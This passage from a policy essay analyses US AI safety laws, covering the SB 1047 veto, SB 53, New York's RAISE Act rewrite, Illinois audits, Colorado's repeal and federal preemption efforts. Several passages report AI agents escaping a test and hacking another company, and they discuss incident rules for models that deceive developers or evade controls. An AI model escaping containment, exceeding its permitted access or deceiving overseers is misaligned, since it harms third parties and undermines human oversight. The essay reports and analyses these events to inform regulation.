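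Anthropic agreed that the science was immature but concluded that the law should require companies to have safety plans and be honest about them, while letting the companies decide what the plans contained. This approach can adapt as the science changes, but it also lets companies write their own rules, with the threat of a lawsuit as the main reason to write strict ones.

On August 15 Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto a state bill before it passed. The amendments adopted that day did not satisfy them all. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new reporting requirements but warned that a company in another state could release an open model that Californians would download. They had defended California's privacy laws against preemption, but on this subject they wanted the state to defer to Congress.

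Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported that she might have opposed it because Wiener might one day run against her daughter to succeed her in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

### One bill, opposite polls

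Just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. A month earlier, AIPI (2024) had found 59% in favor and 20% against. The questions in the two polls were very different, and no change to the bill between them could explain the gap.

The Chamber's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) told people that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It said small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. It then asked for people's views "given everything you just read", though the description had not mentioned preventing a disaster. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber gave its result to a Politico newsletter before publishing the full questions.

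AIPI's question included the argument that California must make developers take proper precautions, and the opponents' claims that supporters were fearmongering and that the bill would create needless red tape and harm innovation.

| Poll | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* | A new agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving | 28% | 46% |
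| AIPI, July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |

The Chamber's line about startups was the most misleading. A small startup doesn't usually spend $100 million on computing for one model. Under the final text, a first fine could reach $20 million only if the model's computing had cost at least $200 million. These fines applied to violations that caused or threatened harm, not to disobeying an official. The line about the agency was fairer, since the bill still included the Frontier Model Division when the Chamber ran its poll.

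Supporters also worded poll questions in ways that made the bill hard to oppose. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a poll for an advocacy group, described a bill under which companies would test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if those systems could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

Few respondents can have known much about SB 1047 before a pollster described it, so their answers depended largely on the description. The best evidence comes from a September poll that AIPI designed with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, because each side had a reason to reject wording that helped the other. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024) reports that more than six in ten of the 1,018 likely California voters surveyed were in favor. A majority probably supported the bill, but the Chamber's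 result suggests that a hostile campaign could have turned many of them against it.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine even though the amendments had weakened the bill.

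In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's size threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

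He was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a terrorist than a huge general-purpose chatbot, and better training methods could let later developers match a $100 million model for much less. The bill would have let a state agency update the computing threshold starting in 2027. But it set the $100 million minimum in law, adjusted only for inflation, so the agency could not have covered a cheap but dangerous model.

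But this is an argument for a broader law, and the veto left the largest models unregulated as well. Size is also a more practical criterion than ability, because a company knows roughly how much computing it will buy before it starts training but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The cost threshold would also have protected the small companies that opponents said they were worried about.

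Newsom's complaint about basic functions is weaker. The bill required a company to assess a model before releasing it, but not to repeat the assessment for each basic task, such as writing an email. The setting in which AI is used matters much more when an employer uses it to choose whom to hire than when the danger is that someone will ask a general-purpose model for help with a weapon.

Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom could answer that a law can cover too few models and still impose the wrong duties on the ones it covers. But he didn't propose a better threshold, and SB 53, the milder successor he signed in 2025, also used computing power to decide which models it covered.

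### Why majorities were not enough

Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold, but it had passed the Assembly with six too few. FastDemocracy's record of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* ends with the veto awaiting consideration in the Senate.

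The bill had public support and passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it. He faced organized opposition to the bill from large employers, investors and senior members of his own party, while the voters who favored it had given him little reason to fear them. Term limits prevented him from running for governor again. AI was also a minor issue in 2024, and voters who supported the bill when a pollster described it were unlikely to remember the veto at a later election.

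That explanation is an inference, since Newsom did not say that lobbying or electoral calculation had influenced him, and no poll measured how many Californians would have voted against a politician over SB 1047. He may have found the critics persuasive. He wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was not against regulating AI in general. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

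Newsom's reasons overlap with those of the bill's opponents, who had also wanted the law to focus on how people use AI and to wait for better science. They may have pressured him or convinced him, and the public record doesn't show which. After the veto, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to help design "workable guardrails". The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that they would keep working on AI safety legislation.

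## State safety laws of 2025 and 2026, and Colorado's retreat

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed its milder successor, SB 53. New York, Connecticut and Illinois enacted their own laws on frontier AI companies over the next ten months. None of the four laws lets officials stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and only Illinois will require companies to hire outside auditors, starting in 2028. Colorado, by contrast, repealed a much broader AI law in May 2026, before it had taken effect.

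### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, counted together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a large company must:

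- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is a safety plan for catastrophic risks;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
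- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for going to the authorities.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

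The company decides which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. Developers could meet the duty to report on each new model with a system card, the document they already release with their models. These duties therefore restrained the leading companies very little at first, although they stop a company from quietly giving up these practices.

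The duty to follow the framework matters more, because the attorney general can sue a large company that breaks its own framework. But the company can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If its next model turned out to be too dangerous under the existing framework, the company could loosen the framework and justify the change up to 30 days later.

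The summaries about internal models are probably the biggest addition. A company can use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. Someone in government will now know what the company thinks the risks are, but the public cannot read the summaries, which are confidential.

SB 53 dropped much of what had made SB 1047 controversial, including the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction against the developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires none.

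The California Legislature's summary of late amendments lists several more concessions. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a news report on the New York law, attributes significant changes in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers.

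### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, whom an AI industry campaign later targeted when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the bill in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it the following year. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026.

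As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) came close to level 4. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with one based on SB 53.

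Route Fifty reports that Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors thought this far too weak, and the talks seemed stuck until legislative leaders won back some of the original bill. The new clauses marked "SB 53 wording" in the table follow the California text that Hochul had offered, so they presumably came from her side.

| Clause | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 | Who wanted the amended version |
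|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban | Hochul, against the sponsors' wishes |
| Court orders | Attorney general can seek an injunction | Fines only | SB 53 wording |
| Large companies | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul, against the sponsors' wishes |
| Smaller models trained on a larger model's output | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule | SB 53 wording |
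| Size of disaster | At least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | SB 53 wording |
| Reportable incidents | Include a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls | Mostly limited to cases where harm occurs | SB 53 wording |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Sponsors; Hochul had offered 15 days |
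| Safety plan | Must describe testing in detail | Must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk | Sponsors, who strengthened the SB 53 wording |
| Officials' access to the plan | Nearly unredacted, on request | No such right | SB 53 wording |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | SB 53 wording for the first fine |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules | Sponsors counted the office as a gain |

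Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for changes before Hochul agreed to sign. Hochul gave a different reason for the changes. In a memo quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, but the amended law removed the duties rather than defining those terms.

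Switching the threshold for the heavier duties from computing costs to revenue lets some powerful companies avoid them. A startup can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold much, and Route Fifty notes that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. Smaller frontier companies must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but in both California and New York, only large companies can be fined for breaking those rules.

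The amended act is stronger than the original in a few places. It covers smaller disasters, adds California's requirement for confidential summaries about internal models, and gives the new office, in the Department of Financial Services, the power to consider further reporting requirements. This rulemaking power may be the sponsors' most valuable gain, because the office can respond to new dangers without waiting for the governor to sign another bill.

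The act also bars large companies from developing or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. The statement mostly covers who owns the company and whom to contact, so filing it is not much like getting a licence. A company that ignored the rule would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share.

The first draft of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employees' rights and protections, but the version the legislature passed did not. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the final law with California's SB 53 and confirms that only SB 53 has whistleblower protections.

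### Illinois requires audits

Illinois was the first state to reach level 3. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which mostly resembles the California and New York laws, on July 6, 2026. But from January 2028 a large company must also hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the company has substantially complied with the act and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

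The audit checks compliance, not whether a model is safe. A company whose framework sets a weak standard can pass by meeting it. But an auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, which outsiders would otherwise learn about only from a leak.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. In Culpepper's theory, business has the most influence over matters that voters don't follow, and few voters are likely to follow the choice of an auditor. Illinois tried to limit the problem with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires companies to give employees monthly updates on their whistleblower complaints and to brief directors every quarter. The same summary describes these protections as stronger than California's, but California's SB 53 already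 required both.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| "Large" company | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
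| Main duties | Framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, model reports, incident reports, disclosure statement | Framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection, annual audit |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Level of restraint | 2 | 2 | 2, rising to 3 in 2028 |

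California returned to audits in 2026 with two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires anyone to undergo one. A California State Senate press release describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework", under which the state will recognize private organizations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. For frontier companies this is level 1, since they can ignore the new assessors. The laws may still help Illinois, which will need qualified auditors by 2028, and they would make it easier for California to require audits later.

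Connecticut's SB 5 is a long law, mostly about other uses of AI, with one section on frontier companies. That section uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other states, and since October 1, 2026 it has protected employees who report catastrophic risks (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Large companies have until January 1, 2027 to set up an internal reporting process, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. The section is closest to level 2, although the information comes from employees rather than a company report. That could make it more useful than its length suggests, because employees can reveal problems that management would rather leave out.

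### Why companies backed these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 as it moved through the Illinois legislature, the Daily Herald reports. This was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and warned against a patchwork of state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that by 2026 OpenAI had endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

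The two companies may support these rules because they believe in them. SB 53 is roughly the kind of law that Anthropic called for in 2024. Supporting SB 315 also meant accepting audits that neither California nor New York required. A company that wanted the lightest possible regulation could have backed a copy of SB 53 and opposed the audits.

They may also prefer rules they already meet. Complying with three state laws that share the same definitions costs a company little more than complying with one, and the company can point to those laws when another state proposes something stricter. Bores told Route Fifty that some in the industry had tried to treat SB 53 as "the ceiling on AI safety". OpenAI gains from a uniform standard that doesn't restrict its releases, and Anthropic gains when the law makes its rivals publish the kind of plan it already publishes.

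The laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the most expensive duties, so they don't fit well with a third common suspicion, that big companies welcome regulation because it drives out small ones.

Both explanations can be true of the same company. Telling them apart would require seeing how a company reacts to a rule that would burden it, such as the original RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases. The pressure that Andrews describes came from the technology industry in general, so it isn't evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. The Illinois audits are a weaker test because they won't delay a model, though they will cost the companies some money and may embarrass them.

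Several technology trade associations opposed even the voluntary SB 813, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, while AI safety groups supported it. Trade associations represent many companies besides the frontier developers, and they may expect a voluntary standard to become compulsory.

The states do have some leverage over the companies. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). A frontier company can't easily leave all three, and once it has written a safety plan for one state, it has little reason to hide the plan from the others.

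### Reports and fines so far

Only SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, so New York and Illinois could not yet have fined anyone under their new laws. Even in California, voters cannot easily find out whether the law is working, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of these reports by January 1, 2027, but it will be anonymized, so readers may not be able to tell which company had an incident or exactly what happened. New York's first summary is due a year later.

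A penalty would be easier to notice, because the attorney general has to sue to collect one.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. It is far from clear whether SB 53 requires a report about such an incident, though most people would probably expect a law on AI safety incidents to do so.

SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident. One is stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in a way that leads to death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which would mean more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A third is a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. Hacking a company does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

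The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It applies even if no one is hurt. It excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking ability is not necessarily a test of deception. So whether OpenAI had to report the hack depends largely on whether its agents deceived the company or merely found a weakness in its security. OpenAI would make that judgment first, and any report it sent would be confidential.

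The original RAISE Act would have made this much simpler. It counted a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that break out of a test and into another company's systems seem to fit both descriptions. Without the rewrite, the act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to notify the state. The narrower definition, which legislators perhaps accepted as a technicality, made a difference to a real case within months.

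California's attorney general could also argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, which the law requires large companies to do. The state would have to show that OpenAI had promised a precaution it didn't take, and the penalty could not exceed $1 million per violation.

The fines are very small for companies of this size. The largest in any of the three laws, $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that amount about every 80 minutes, and California's $1 million in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, but 67 maximum fines for repeat violations would total only about 1% of that company's annual revenue.

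Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a fine of up to $100 million for its first violation that caused harm.

A company might still obey the newer laws for reasons other than the fine. A lawsuit by a state attorney general makes headlines and worries business customers, and a published safety plan gives injured people something to cite if they sue under other laws. These effects are real but hard to estimate. If delaying a release would cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, it won't delay just to avoid a $1 million penalty.

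### Colorado repeals its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with how businesses use AI, not with catastrophic risks from the largest models. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to run risk-management programs, carry out impact assessments and take steps to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Both a landlord who used software to screen tenants and the company that made the software could have had duties under the Act.

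This was close to the approach Newsom seemed to favor when he complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting. It was politically harder to keep because a law about risky settings affects employers, banks, insurers and hospitals as well as AI companies, which gives far more businesses a reason to fight it.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the act and publicly invited legislators to revise it on the day he signed it. Legislators delayed the act twice, eventually to June 30, 2026. Technology companies warned that its requirements would drive business out of the state, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts. Polis also supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC, a privacy group that defends state laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 attorneys general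 who opposed it.

In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. xAI argued that the law violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection by forcing developers to build the state's preferred views into their products. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, through a task force that resulted from Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

On April 27 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement without having to decide whether the act was constitutional. Weiser had agreed to the suspension because legislators were already planning to rewrite the law, as LexBlog explains. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the suspension as a court blocking the state, which wrongly suggests that xAI won on the merits.

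About two weeks later the legislature sent Polis a replacement, SB 26-189, which he signed on May 14. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers and relies on notices, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It also drops the bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

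xAI's lawsuit probably sped up the legislature, and the Justice Department's support for the suit showed other states what they might face. But it's hard to give xAI most of the credit for the weaker law. Polis had been asking for one for two years, and the replacement passed with broad support from both parties, CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's pending case could delay it.

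Colorado and New York each passed a law that required companies to prevent harm, then replaced it with one that mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. New York did so without a lawsuit, which suggests that a reluctant governor is enough to bring about such a change.

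## The fight in Congress over overriding state AI laws

Congress could override the new laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. The technology industry and Republican leaders pressed it to do so from the spring of 2025, but no attempt had become law by December 2026.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. The moratorium would have covered almost any state law that specifically regulated AI, from safety plans for frontier models to rules on software that screens job applicants. It offered no federal rules in exchange. Adam Thierer of the center-right R Street Institute recalled in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) that the main objection was "You can't preempt something with nothing."

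The sponsors chose the budget bill because senators can't filibuster it, so it needed only a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But everything in such a bill has to concern spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal program for broadband internet. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), the bill would have added $500 million for AI development and denied it to states that heavily regulated AI companies. Democrats argued that the wording also let the Commerce Department take back money from the existing program, which would have been a far bigger threat to those states.

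State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Whatever they thought of AI, state officials had a reason to object because Congress would be taking power away from them. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led a group of 17 Republican governors against it. Child-safety groups feared losing state protections for children online.

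The populist right, which distrusts big technology companies, also turned against the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and would otherwise have voted no. In Culpepper's terms, the measure advanced while the politics was quiet and lost support once people noticed it.

The most important senator to change sides was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics expected companies to use that condition to challenge them in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and backed an amendment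 to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, but he kept campaigning for preemption. Other senators who liked preemption had little reason to vote for a measure that was about to lose.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump urged them on, warning that China would otherwise "easily catch us in the AI race". Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors objected, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. By March 2026 the White House and House Republicans had a third idea, attaching preemption to a package of popular bills on children's online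 safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Each of the three plans relied on attaching preemption to a bill that members wanted to pass for other reasons. This is a common way to get an unpopular measure through Congress, and it suggests that the sponsors doubted they could win a vote on preemption alone.

### What the administration could do without Congress

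Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the defense bill plan failed. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't override a state law.

The order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To win, the task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the BEAD money left over after they have paid for their broadband networks. Broadband Breakfast put that money at $21 billion across all states and territories, more than forty times the new money at stake in the moratorium. States can also challenge the funding condition in court, and Colorado's attorney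 general threatened to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The agencies carried out the order slowly. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, due within 90 days, had stalled as of May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

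A White House letter with no legal force may have helped stop a state AI bill in Utah. HB 286, proposed by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In June, Fiefia beat an incumbent in the Republican primary for the state senate by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but defying the White House on AI clearly didn't prevent him from winning.

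On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was a four-page set of recommendations that imposed no duties and overrode no state laws, as the National Law Review points out.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, went further in its legal claims. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. Courts do sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law even when the federal law doesn't say so. But a policy statement only gives the agency's interpretation of the law, and a judge can disagree. The privacy group EPIC told the commission that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The commission's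 example was out of date, because Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks earlier.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of these disputes by late November 2026. The closest case was in Colorado, where legislators rewrote the law before a judge could rule on the challenge by xAI and the Justice Department. The administration therefore had some success at frightening states but had not yet shown that it could beat one in court.

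### An offer of federal rules in exchange

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in return for preemption. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models but could still regulate how people use them. Both the preemption and the main federal rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the draft's release so soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 was probably no coincidence.

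Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that a compromise was unavoidable because preemption would need votes from both parties. But industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A group of 203 state legislators asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption provision. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They expected the industry to "weaponize such a provision in court", even against state laws that the draft was meant to leave alone. Massachusetts legislators also warned Trahan that the plan could severely weaken their state's consumer protections.

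In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with narrower preemption of state laws. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor from Indiana, said the break-in was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

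### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, its 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches New York's, and its yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. But it goes further than any of the three states' laws in several places.

| | California, New York and Illinois laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
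|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties apply to | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI |
| Safety plan | Company chooses its own standards | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Outside audits | Illinois only, from 2028 | Yearly, plus continuing review of the biggest companies |
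| Losing control of a model | Generally reportable only if it causes harm | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |

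The spending test would cover rich startups with little revenue, which the state laws mostly miss. The daily fines would also be harder to ignore. A company that broke a rule for a year could owe $365 million, or about 1.8% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could ask to receive them.

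The bill requires two outside checks, which would put it at level 3. Every large company would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. The largest, with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan itself is good enough, which no state auditor does. This organization could see unredacted records and would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months.

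However, the reviewers would apply a loose standard. They would accept a company's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a lot of danger. The company would have to reply to the reviewer's recommendations but would not have to follow them unless regulations required it. Companies would pay their reviewers, although the Commerce Department could revoke the license of any reviewer that was not independent of the industry.

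The emergency orders would reach level 4. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The company could challenge it in federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

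This is much stronger than anything the states have enacted, but it depends on one political appointee being willing to use it. A reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act. The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds. The threshold for an order is also high. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable, but it would not have justified an order unless it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

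### What the states would lose

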